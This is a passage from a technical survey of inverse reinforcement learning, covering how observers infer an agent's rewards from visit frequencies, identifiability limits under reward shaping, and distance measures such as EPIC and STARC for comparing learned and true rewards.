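where maximum causal entropy gives the probability of each path. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, searches for the weights that make s₀ most likely. It calculates the usual slope for each possible past and averages the slopes, giving more weight to pasts that are more probable given s₀ and the current weights. Dynamic programming makes it unnecessary to list the paths one by one.

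This requires a model of how the world works, which the robot has in the small grids used in the 2019 experiments. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) trains neural networks to work backwards from a state to the actions that could have led there. In simulated robots, the method reproduced a specific skill from a single state sampled from a policy optimal for that skill.

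How much the robot can learn from one state depends on what would have happened if Alice had been indifferent. Suppose she has crossed the room 50 times, and a careless person breaks the vase on 5% of crossings. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have an 8% chance of surviving, so finding it intact is 13 times as likely if she always avoids it as if she doesn't care. After five crossings, the ratio would be only 1.3. The robot therefore has to know, or assume, how long Alice has been there.

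The vase's distance from Alice's usual routes matters for the same reason. If the vase stands in a corner where a careless person would break it on one crossing in a thousand, it would survive 50 crossings with a probability of 0.95, so the ratio is 1.05. Shah and Krasheninnikov report as a limitation of their algorithm that the robot learns almost nothing about a vase far from those routes. But the robot would be wrong to learn more, because it should expect a vase in that corner to be intact whether or not Alice cares about it.

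The robot can use the same reasoning to infer goals it should pursue. Apples do not get into a basket by themselves, so a full basket beside an apple tree is strong evidence that Alice wants apples. Dust would settle on the vase without any effort from her, so it is not evidence that she likes dust. The robot could learn more from a clean vase, because someone has to wipe it.

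## Checking whether a frequently visited state is a valued one

An observer who knows how the agent chooses and how its environment works can correct for much of what makes raw visit counts misleading. But observers are often wrong about one or the other, and the methods still produce an estimate. Some of these errors can be detected from the record of visits, but others can't, however long the record is.

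### Passages

A passage is a state that the agent visits in order to get somewhere else, as it does with H. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a case in which the passage is unpleasant. Their MDP also has three states. In the common state, where the agent earns nothing, it can stay or try to leave. An attempt succeeds with a small probability and takes the agent to the passage, which costs it 1 per step. There it can stay or move on to the goal, which pays a large reward once and sends the agent back to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving. If one attempt in 15 succeeds and the goal pays 20, this policy gives the following figures:

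| State | Reward | Visit frequency | State value relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0.882 | 0 |
| Passage | −1 | 0.059 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 0.059 | 18.9 |

Rewards are not discounted here, so a state's value is the sum of what the agent receives from there on above its average of 1.12 per step. The agent visits the passage exactly as often as the goal, although its reward is −1 in the passage and 20 at the goal. The two state values are also close, because the passage leads straight to the goal.

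Confusing value with reward can do serious harm if somebody acts on the estimate. Suppose an observer estimates the other two rewards correctly but puts the passage's reward above 1.25. The best policy under these estimates is to stay in the passage forever, which actually earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible. An estimate that mixes 87% reward with 13% value is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has the same effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the frequently visited state is hard enough to leave.

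They also show that a common way of learning rewards makes this mistake. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge each clip only by the rewards within it. If people also consider what is likely to follow, and each clip shows a single transition, the estimated reward equals the state value plus a constant. In one experiment they discuss, an agent trained on learned rewards to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes how to correct this by scoring each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state and estimating rewards and values together.

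In a record of visits, a passage is a state that the agent leaves as soon as it can, usually for the same few places. A short stay proves little, since the agent also has to leave R after one step. A better test is to change the layout so that the agent no longer needs the passage. If the agent is given the option of staying in R, for example, the visit frequency of H falls from 0.500 to 0.25, and that of R rises from 0.355 to 0.71. An agent that moved at random would also visit H less often after this change, with a frequency of 0.40. The further fall from 0.40 to 0.25 is evidence that the agent would rather stay in R than return to H.

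### Traps

A trap is a state that the agent has difficulty leaving. The common state in the table accounts for 88% of visits, although it has the lowest value and the agent tries to leave at every step. An observer who can see actions can easily recognize the trap, because the agent keeps choosing to leave and fails 14 times per stay on average.

If only states are visible, a trapped agent and a contented one can produce the same record. An average stay of 15 steps is the shortest possible in this MDP, but it would be evidence of contentment if the agent could leave whenever it liked. So the observer has to know how quickly an agent trying to leave would get out. Counting stays instead of steps would give all three states the same number, which removes the false preference for the common state but doesn't reveal the agent's real preference for the goal.

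### Mistakes, ignorance and learning

Softmax choice already allows for random mistakes, but mistakes that always go in the same direction distort the estimate more. Suppose the reward in R is a benefit to the agent's health many years later, and the agent wrongly believes that L provides it. The agent will go left 71% of the time, and all the earlier methods will rate L as the better side. The ignored portals in Kim and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect.

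If an agent often visits a state only because of a mistaken belief, its visits will change when it learns the facts. An observer who can inform the agent can test this directly, because a real preference for the state would persist. Otherwise, the observer has to include the agent's beliefs in the model and needs some independent evidence of what they are.

Agents in new surroundings correct some of their mistakes by themselves, so their visits reflect different beliefs at different times. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated an agent in a 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two rewarded cells, where moves sometimes went sideways. Each reward could take five values, and the observer started by giving each of the 25 combinations a probability of 4%. The agent did not know how the environment worked. It started with all its action values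 at zero, updated them after every path, and chose actions by softmax with β = 2.

After 181 paths, an observer who assumed that the agent's policy was fixed gave the true combination a probability barely above 4%. The earliest paths misled the observer most. An observer can detect learning by comparing early visits with late ones, and then discard the early ones. Giles and Chan note that their result supports the common method of letting people practise a task before recording them.

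Modelling how the agent learns is a better remedy, if the observer can do it. With the right model, the observer could infer more about rewards from a learning agent than from one with a settled policy when β was 2, but less when β was 10. The method also tolerated some error in the model. In one set of tests, the observer misjudged how far back the agent spread the credit for a reward, but over a wide range of such errors it still gave the true combination a probability of at least 20%.

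Giles and Chan use a small example to show why learners can be so informative. Two buttons each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. An agent that knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't infer its taste in fruit from its choices. A learner that gets an apple on its first try and presses the same button again probably likes apples.

### Short records

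Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the observed shares of actions and transitions converge to the true probabilities if the agent keeps returning to every state and trying every action there. Convergence depends more on how many times the agent returns to each state than on the total number of steps. In half of all cases, the agent in Marklund and colleagues' MDP is still in the common state after ten attempts to leave, and an observer who stopped then would have seen no other state. Even in 1,000 steps, the agent visits the goal only about 59 times, with a standard deviation of 6.5.

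A simple check is to split the record in two and compare how often the agent visits each state in each half. If the frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, the agent is still changing or the record is too short. Agreement is weaker evidence that the agent has settled and the record is long enough, because both halves may miss a part of the environment that the agent rarely enters.

### Rewards that no record can tell apart

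Now suppose that the observer has an unlimited record of a settled agent and knows the environment, the discount factor and β. The rewards are still not determined. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, assign an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and change the reward for a step from s to s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the same discounted amount one step later, so all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state. All action values in state s fall by Φ(s), so the differences between them stay the same. The optimal policy therefore doesn't change, and neither does the behaviour of a softmax agent.

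Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, apart from rescaling the rewards or adding a constant, shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. If the task is fixed, more changes preserve them, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* describes all of these changes.

The table shows the effect of giving R a potential of 1 or 2 and the other states a potential of 0. The reward for moving left or for a step in L is 0 in every case.

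| Potential of R | Reward for moving right | Reward for a step in R | Share of moves to the right | Predicted share if L leads to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true rewards) | 0 | 1 | 71% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 71% | 76% |
| 2 | 1.8 | −1 | 71% | 88% |

The middle row is the reward function that the anchor method returned from the choice counts. In the last row, the agent seems to dislike being in R but enjoy going there. All three reward functions fit the original record equally well.

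They differ in the last column, after the earlier change of layout that makes L lead to R instead of H. Shaping would still be harmless if the observer also applied it to the new step, adding 0.9 or 1.8 to that step's reward. But the record contains no step from L to R, so an observer who has learned only that a step in L gives a reward of 0 will use that number for the new step and make the wrong prediction.

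### One reward function for every choice of values

Cao and colleagues show how large this ambiguity is for an agent of the maximum causal entropy type. The observer can choose any state values v(s) at all. Exactly one reward function then produces both these values and the observed policy:

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), summed over next states s′

If we set v to 0 everywhere in the three-state example, the rewards are the log probabilities, −0.34 for right and −1.24 for left, and 0 in L and R. These would be the rewards of an agent whose future is equally good whatever it does. The true soft values are 6.53 for H, 6.88 for R and 5.88 for L, and the formula returns the true rewards when we use them. Lowering the value of R to 4.88 gives the last row of the table.

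The result follows from counting unknowns. The example has four unknown rewards, one for each of the two moves at H and one each for a step in L and in R. The policy gives only one independent number, the probability of going right, so three unknowns remain, one for each state. In general, n states with k actions each have nk rewards, and the policy gives n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns.

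### Observing the agent under a second set of conditions

To separate immediate reward from what comes later, Cao and colleagues propose observing agents with the same rewards but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. In the three-state example with β = 1,

log [π(right|H)/π(left|H)] = [r(right) − r(left)] + γ [r(R) − r(L)]

With γ = 0.9, the log ratio is 0.9. If the agent has the true rewards and γ = 0.5, the log ratio is 0.5 and the agent goes right 62% of the time. Under the shaped rewards in the table, it would go right 71% or 79% of the time. From the two log ratios, the observer can solve for both brackets, which are 0 and 1, and learn that the agent likes R and is indifferent to the moves themselves.

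If a process has a known chance of ending after each step, raising that chance has the same effect as lowering the discount factor. A second discount factor can therefore come from changing that chance, even if the agent is no more impatient.

Whether this determines all the rewards depends on a condition that Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing. Write γ̃ and P̃ for the second discount factor and transition probabilities. The condition is that there are no two functions w and w̃, both varying between states, for which

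w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for every s and a

The left side is a change in the rewards that can't be detected under the first conditions, and the right side is one that can't be detected under the second. If they are equal, the change can't be detected from either set of observations. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the same idea in terms of shaping, where identification fails if two different potentials, one for each environment, can make the shaped rewards identical.

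When the condition holds, only an added constant remains undetermined. The three-state example fails the condition because its four moves give one equation each, but w and w̃ have six unknown values between them. A change in the reward at H relative to L and R goes undetected because the agent never chooses between H and either L or R. If the agent can also wait at H for a step, there is a fifth equation, and two discount factors are then enough.

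Meeting the condition does not guarantee a precise estimate. With 500 visits to H under each discount factor, the standard error of r(R) − r(L) is about 0.34 for factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but about 1.4 for factors of 0.9 and 0.8, which is larger than the difference itself. Cao and colleagues recommend checking whether the system of equations is well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policy do not become large errors in the rewards.

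The theorem also requires the rewards to be the same in both cases and the observer to know β, both discount factors and both sets of transition probabilities. If the second agent's rewards are only similar to the first's, the observer will mistake the differences between them for information about the future.

Watching an agent that has a deadline can replace watching it in a second environment. As the deadline approaches, the agent has less future to consider, so its choices increasingly reflect immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that one environment can then be enough if the rewards do not change over time and the observer knows the reward at the end. If the agent could wait at H, a two-step task would be enough, but the observer would have to see the agent perform it many times.

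Observing an agent while it is still learning can also help. In another test, Giles and Chan used four reward functions that differed only by shaping, so a settled agent behaved the same under all of them. When the agent was still learning and had β = 5, the observer became practically certain of the true reward function within 500 paths.

This observer knew that the agent's estimates started at zero. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one with unshaped rewards whose initial estimates include the potential. If an agent tries R and then returns to it, R was better than the agent expected, but an observer who doesn't know what the agent expected still can't tell whether R is a valued state.

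### When only the states are visible

Two actions can have the same transition probabilities and differ only in how pleasant they are. Such a pair is especially informative if the observer sees actions, because what follows has the same distribution whichever action the agent chooses. The log ratio of the two choice probabilities therefore equals β times the difference in immediate reward. Cao and colleagues' results imply that if the agent chooses one of these actions more often than the other, its reward function can't depend on the state alone.

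An observer who sees only the states loses this evidence and can also estimate the states' values less accurately. Suppose the agent at H can either walk or run to R, and running costs it 1. It walks to R 56% of the time, runs there 21% of the time and goes left 23% of the time. The log ratio of walking to running is 1.0, which equals the cost of running. An observer who sees only that the agent goes to R 77% of the time concludes that R is worth 1.35 more than L, when the true difference is 1. If the observer corrects for availability by treating both ways to R as equally attractive, the estimate falls to 0.58. The right correction depends on how much the agent dislikes running, which the observer can't learn from the states alone.

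If the observer can safely assume that rewards depend only on the state, a single environment may be enough. Cao and colleagues prove that, if moves always succeed, such rewards are determined up to a constant if and only if the agent's choices link all the states. OptV needs the same kind of link to compare the states' values. The three-state example meets this condition once the agent can wait at H. The assumption that rewards depend only on the state would be false if the agent had a hidden choice between walking and running.

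### Preferences and irrationality

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without this knowledge. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, errors and biases. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to infer which reward function and planner produced it.

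Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because there is always some planner that turns it into the observed policy. For an agent that always goes right at H, the possibilities include:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 in R, 0 elsewhere | Chooses the best policy |
| −1 in R, 0 elsewhere | Chooses the worst policy |
| 0 everywhere | Follows the observed policy whatever the rewards are |
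| 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Maximises the immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Minimises the immediate reward |

Observing the agent in more environments would not separate the first two rows, because maximising a reward and minimising its negative always lead to the same behaviour. This makes the problem worse than the one Cao and colleagues solve. It also leaves the observer with no safe way to act. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem that, for any policy the observer adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible. Tossing a coin to choose a side at H meets this bound exactly, because it loses on average half as much as always choosing the wrong side.

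A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this does not help:

1. Any pair that fits can be turned into the observed policy by applying the planner to the rewards, which takes only a short program.
2. From the policy, another short program can build any of the last three pairs in the table.
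3. The last three pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the rewards also takes only a short program, so the true reward function and its negative are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that the pair we would consider reasonable for a human is probably much more complex than the simplest one, because it has to specify each bias in detail. The anchoring bias, for example, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this claim about complexity as a conjecture, supported by the variation in people's judgements of what is rational, and Step 4 does not depend on it. Simplicity might still favour the true rewards over their negative by a few bits, but the choice of programming language could reverse that advantage, and no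 observation could correct the reversal.

### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that an observer can make a few assumptions about the planner and the rewards and learn the rest from data. In a follow-up essay, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". His example is a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and expect to lose.

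To tell whether Alice loves Bob or wants money, we would normally watch how she responds to him in other situations. Armstrong replies that this works only because we already assume she is like other people. It is logically possible for an agent to love Bob but behave in every situation like someone who wants money, and we ignore this possibility because such an agent would not be human. People largely agree on assumptions of this kind, for example that being drunk makes someone less rational, so he suggests extracting them from people and giving them to the observer.

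A commenter objects that the assumptions people use to interpret one another are just as hard to identify from behaviour as their preferences. Armstrong agrees that extracting them is no easier, but he thinks that looking inside the agent could help. Two algorithms that behave identically can differ in which outcomes they label internally as good. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it does not rule out this approach. Applying it to humans would require finding these labels in the brain, and neither the essay nor its discussion offers a worked-out method.

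A softmax agent with β = 1 that prefers state R to state L behaves identically to one with β = −1 and the opposite values. In simple cases like this, assuming that β is positive rules out the second agent, so the observer can infer that the agent values R above L. This is a weak assumption about almost any agent that knows its surroundings, since it means only that the agent does better than chance by its own standards. An observer who also knows β roughly can estimate roughly how much more the agent values R.

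The assumption helps much less when the agent's errors are systematic. The agent that goes to L for its health also does better than chance by its own standards, given its beliefs, but the observer still gets the order wrong. Assuming softmax choice didn't help the observer in the portal experiment or in the grid with the learning agent either. In each case, the observer needed to know something specific about what the agent knew. Modest assumptions therefore help most with familiar, repeated choices whose results the agent sees quickly, and least with rare choices or distant consequences.

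## Comparing the estimate with the true values

In a simulation, researchers choose the observed agent's rewards themselves, so they can compare an estimate with the truth. The result depends on how they measure accuracy, because an estimate can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. In the three-state example, different measures give very different results for raw visit frequencies. As estimates of the state values, the frequencies are 0.500 for H, 0.355 for R and 0.145 for L, while the true values are 3.37, 4.03 and 3.03.

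### Errors, correlations and decisions

The largest error is the greatest difference between the estimate and the true value in any state, and the average error is the mean of these differences across states. For the raw frequencies, they are 3.68 and 3.14, mostly because frequencies and values have different units. After the linear rescaling that minimizes squared error, they are still 0.53 and 0.35, although the true values span only 1.00. These measures suit an observer who has to add the estimate to something else, such as its own rewards. They don't reflect whether an error matters, since adding 10 to every estimate makes both errors much larger without changing any choice between states.

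The linear correlation disregards the level and the scale:

ρ = Σ (V̂(s) − m̂)(V(s) − m) / √( Σ (V̂(s) − m̂)² × Σ (V(s) − m)² )

where V̂ is the estimate, and m̂ and m are the means of the estimated and true values. It is 0.43 for the raw frequencies. The measure is useful when the scale is unknown but the relative sizes of the differences matter. A few extreme states can dominate it, however. In Marklund and colleagues' MDP with the unpleasant passage, the estimate that mixes 87% reward with 13% value has a correlation of 0.995 with the true rewards, because both are far higher at the goal than elsewhere, yet it leads to the worst possible policy.

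Rank correlation uses only the order of the states. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of states ranked correctly minus the number ranked in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The raw frequencies correctly rank R and H above L but wrongly rank H above R, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Tau is suitable for an observer who needs a full ranking and doesn't know the scale. It gives every pair the same weight, so the ranking R, L, H also has a tau of 1/3, even though it puts the best state first and the raw frequencies don't.

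Another measure is the share of states in which the estimate identifies the best action. H is the only state with a choice, and the raw frequencies correctly favour going right, so the share is 100%. This measure is natural for predicting or copying an agent that usually chooses well, but it counts a mistake the same whether the action gap is 0.01 or 10.

Regret measures how much value such mistakes lose. It is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy derived from the estimate. Potapov and Rodionov's comparison of average rewards was a rough test of this kind. At H, the raw frequencies lead to the right choice, so the regret is 0. If the observer could instead place the agent in any state and let it continue from there, the observer would choose H and lose 4.03 − 3.37 = 0.66. This is more than the average loss of 0.55 from picking a state at random.

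| Measure | Score of the raw visit frequencies |
|---|---|
| Largest error, after the best rescaling | 0.53 |
| Average error, after the best rescaling | 0.35 |
| Linear correlation | 0.43 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 |
| States with a choice where the best action is correct | 1 of 1 |
| Regret when choosing between L and R | 0 |
| Regret when choosing where to place the agent | 0.66 |

A regret of 0.66 is hard to interpret without knowing the difference in value between the best and worst options. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which infers how people weigh competing priorities, therefore divides regret by that difference. By this measure, placing the agent in H loses 66% of the difference. The paper reports the average and the worst case separately, along with the error in the estimated weights.

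Regret is the right measure for an observer who will act on the estimate, but low regret in one environment is weak evidence of low regret in another. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give an example with three states that a user prefers in the order A, B, C. An agent that has learned the order A, C, B correctly goes to A. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state. Measuring regret also requires a planner, and high regret may be caused by the planner rather than the estimate.

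### EPIC

Comparing the reward functions directly avoids the need for a planner. A plain average error is an unsuitable measure, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that doubling all rewards changes no preference but can create an arbitrarily large error. Conversely, a reward function with tiny values and its negative are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour.

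Gleave and colleagues' distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, disregards scale, added constants and potential-based shaping. The calculation has three steps:

1. Replace the reward for each step from s to s′ with R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)], where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random from chosen distributions.
2. Calculate the linear correlation ρ between the two converted reward functions over a chosen distribution of steps, called the coverage distribution.
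3. Take √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance.

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Step 1 removes shaping because the potential at s lowers the reward for every step out of s, and so the average reward from s, by the same amount. Subtracting that average cancels the potential. The potential at s′ cancels in a similar way.

When rewards depend only on the state, the formula in step 1 simplifies to γ times the difference between the reward in s′ and the average reward. With uniform distributions over all nine steps between the three states in the example, the true rewards become 0.6 for a step into R and −0.3 for any other step. The nine steps include some that the agent cannot take, such as L to R.

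The reward function that the anchor method returned, 0.9 for moving from H to R and 0 for everything else, has an EPIC distance of 0.58 from the true one. Its predictions are perfect in the original layout, but not after the layout was changed so that L leads to R. If the method had assigned 0.9 to moving into R from any state, the distance would have been 0.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits regret. If an agent follows the best policy for an estimate B when the true reward is A, then

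regret ≤ 16 K ‖A‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖A‖ measures the size of the true rewards, and K is large enough that K times the coverage distribution is at least the probability of every step under either reward's best policy, at every time. The bound holds for any transition probabilities that meet this condition, including ones nobody has tested. The numbers can be far too loose to use, though. In the three-state example with uniform coverage, the distance would have to be well below 0.01 before the bound was tighter than the obvious limit of 4.74, the most that an agent starting at H can earn.

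"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" reports encouraging results from an experiment that learned rewards in a maze and then moved its wall. Two learned reward functions with EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward led to good performance in both mazes, while two with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 led to poor performance in both.

The measured distance depends on which steps the coverage distribution contains. Gleave and colleagues show this with a reward function called Mirage. It equals the true reward except near one remote state, where its reward is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when they sampled steps from random behaviour, and almost 0 when they sampled from an expert's behaviour. But an agent trained on Mirage scored about −30, compared with −5 for one trained on the true reward. A mixture of expert and random behaviour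 reached the remote state often enough to raise the distance to 0.40. The coverage distribution should therefore include states that the observed agent rarely visits but that someone acting on the estimate might enter.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues, who include Gleave, object that EPIC's bound compares regret with the size of the rewards instead of with what a policy can gain or lose. Adding a large potential to the true rewards, for example, increases the bound although nothing more is at stake. They propose a family of distances called STARC, for standardised reward comparison, which depend on the environment's transition probabilities. One member of the family works as follows:

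1. Choose any fixed policy π and calculate its state values under the reward function R.
2. Replace each reward with E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], averaged over the possible next states S′. This is how much better it is to take action a than to follow π.
3. Divide all the results by their overall size, for example the square root of the sum of their squares.
4. Do the same for the other reward function and measure the distance between the two results.

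Suppose π tosses a coin at H. Under the true rewards, going right is 0.45 better than the coin toss and going left is 0.45 worse. If we treat the raw visit frequencies as rewards, the differences are 0.095 and −0.095. After the division in step 3, both pairs become 0.71 and −0.71, so the STARC distance is 0.

| Reward function compared with the true one | EPIC distance (0 to 1) | STARC distance (0 to 2) |
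|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every step into R, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 for moving from H to R, otherwise 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Raw visit frequencies as rewards | 0.67 | 0 |
| True rewards with the sign reversed | 1 | 2 |

The two middle rows differ because STARC compares rewards in the environment as it is, where only whether R is better than L matters. EPIC also includes steps that would be possible only if the layout changed. If the agent can also wait at H, while π still chooses left or right with equal probability, the STARC distance for the same frequencies rises from 0 to 1.03. H then has the highest frequency among the available next states, so an agent guided by these frequencies would wait there forever and earn nothing.

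Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a STARC distance is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also prove an upper bound on the true value lost by switching to a policy that is at least as good under the estimate. The loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the difference in true value between the best and worst policies. For any two reward functions, some such switch loses at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, although the constants depend on the environment. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

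EPIC has no such lower bound. Gleave and colleagues explained that no distance can provide one for every environment, because regret is always 0 when the next state is random regardless of what the agent does. STARC avoids this problem by treating each environment separately.

In a test with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments of 32 states, the STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. It did less well with a simulated robot arm, where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for opposite ones. The estimates put the reward functions in the expected order, but 0.90 was too far from 0 to show that the first pair was equivalent.

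STARC is the better choice if the observer knows which environment it will use the estimate in, because the observer can then calculate the distance with that environment's transition probabilities. If the future environment is uncertain, EPIC with broad coverage is more informative.

### Too few observed steps

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's broad coverage is a problem because it includes steps unlike any in the training data, where the learned rewards may be meaningless. The paper proposes DARD, which relies on steps closer to those the environment allows. Skalse and colleagues reply that impossible steps can still affect it, and that DARD has no proven bound on regret.

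Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, make a related criticism of EPIC and DARD. Both average over steps whose rewards may be unknown, so the averages no longer cancel the shaping properly. In a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, for example, the formulas cover 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves only to neighbouring cells can produce fewer than 400. The paper's own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to reduce this error. The paper also criticises STARC because computing state values can take as long as training a policy, which comparing rewards directly was supposed to avoid.

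In experiments, SRRD gave smaller distances between rewards inferred from the same agent, and larger distances between rewards inferred from different agents, than earlier distance measures did. This helps tell agents apart. But an inference method that was consistently wrong about each agent in a different way could produce the same result, so the result is weak evidence that the inferred rewards are accurate.

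### Sets of reward functions

Some methods return every reward function that fits the behaviour, so comparing the estimate with the truth requires a distance between sets. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) use the Hausdorff distance in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This is the largest distance from any reward function in either set to the closest one in the other set.

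Checking the distance in only one direction could give a perfect score to an answer with no information about preferences. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the true set contains all reward functions under which R is at least as good as L. If an observer returns only the reward function that is 0 everywhere, the distance from the estimate to the true set is 0, because that function belongs to the true set. The distance from the true set to the estimate is 1, because the true set also includes the function that assigns 1 to R and −1 to L.

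Kim and colleagues check only whether the estimated set includes rewards outside the target set. This is reasonable because they assume that the estimated set contains every target reward, so including extra rewards is the only possible error.

The distance between individual reward functions can be their largest difference in any state and action, as in Metelli and colleagues' main results, or a measure closer to regret. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) uses a distance that bounds the value lost by following the best policy for the estimated reward. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) proposes a stricter comparison of sets than the Hausdorff distance, so two sets that are close by its measure are also close by the Hausdorff distance. Each reward function that fits the agent's behavior corresponds to a choice of state values and penalties for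 the actions that the agent never takes, and the paper compares the true and estimated rewards for the same choice.

Metelli and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the state, the action and the time step, small errors in the estimated transition probabilities cause only small errors in the set of rewards under which the agent's behaviour is optimal. They assume the agent is optimal, so the set depends only on the transition probabilities and which actions the agent takes, not on how often it takes them.

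The result fails if rewards can depend only on the state. In one counterexample, the agent's action makes one state slightly more likely than another, but the observer estimates that it makes that state slightly less likely. The observer then infers the opposite preference, and the Hausdorff distance is at least 1 no matter how small the error in the estimated probability. So a poor score may come from a choice about which the agent was nearly indifferent, and which the observer couldn't have interpreted reliably.

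### When nobody knows the true values

With people and animals, there are no true rewards to compare the estimate with. The easiest substitute is to fit the estimate to part of the record and predict the rest, as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi routes. The choice of score matters here too. In the three-state example, an observer who gives moving right a probability of 71% and one who gives it 99% both correctly identify the agent's most likely move, but they differ in the average log probability they give to the moves the agent actually makes. The first observer scores −0.60 and the second −1.34, compared with −0.69 for an observer who assumes a coin toss.

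Rewards can predict an agent's behavior well and still be wrong. The shaped reward functions in the earlier example would all score equally well on any held-out part of the same record. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the difference between the predicted and actual paths separately from the error in the rewards.

Predicting behaviour in a changed environment is a more demanding test. Suppose L now leads to R. The true rewards predict that 60% of moves from H will be to the right, and a shaped alternative predicts 76%. About 100 visits to H would separate the two predictions by three standard errors. The observed agent must know about the change and still want the same things, or the observer will wrongly attribute a failed prediction to the rewards.

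Researchers can repeat such a test many times in simulation. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns each estimate in deterministic environments, then evaluates it in 1,000 new environments with random transitions. The results were best when the training environments were chosen for what they could reveal, and about three times worse when they were taken in turn. An observer of people or animals might be able to change the environment only a few times, so it would be important to choose environments in which the competing reward functions predict different behavior.

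Another option is to check whether the estimated rewards separate good behaviour from bad. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) does this for robot tasks that involve pushing an object and turning a pen in a robot hand. The check requires an independent way to recognise good behaviour, which is easier to find for a robot's task than for a person's life.

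Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing estimates from several methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. This would help if the methods made different mistakes, but not with the agent that is mistaken about its health, because methods that assume a well-informed agent are all wrong about it in the same way.

### Value alignment verification

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proposes a short test, similar to a driving test, of whether a robot acts in line with a person's values. In the exact version, the robot passes if and only if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function. In the approximate version, the value of its policy may fall short of the optimum by at most ε in any state. The test can be much shorter than reward learning because it doesn't require working out the robot's exact rewards.

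Brown and colleagues begin with a person who knows their own reward function and a robot that always maximises some weighted sum of the same features. For each state, let a be an optimal action for the person and b an action that is not. Let Φ(s,a) be the discounted feature totals that follow action a if the person's optimal policy takes over afterwards. The robot is aligned if its weights w satisfy

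w · [Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)] > 0 for every such s, a and b

The inequality is strict to exclude reward functions such as 0 everywhere, which would make every action optimal for the robot, including bad ones. Many of the conditions are usually redundant, and a standard calculation removes them. In the three-state example, the only one left is that R must have a higher weight than L. A robot that used raw visit frequencies as rewards would pass this test, but it would fail a test for the task of placing the agent if that test included a choice between starting at H and starting at R.

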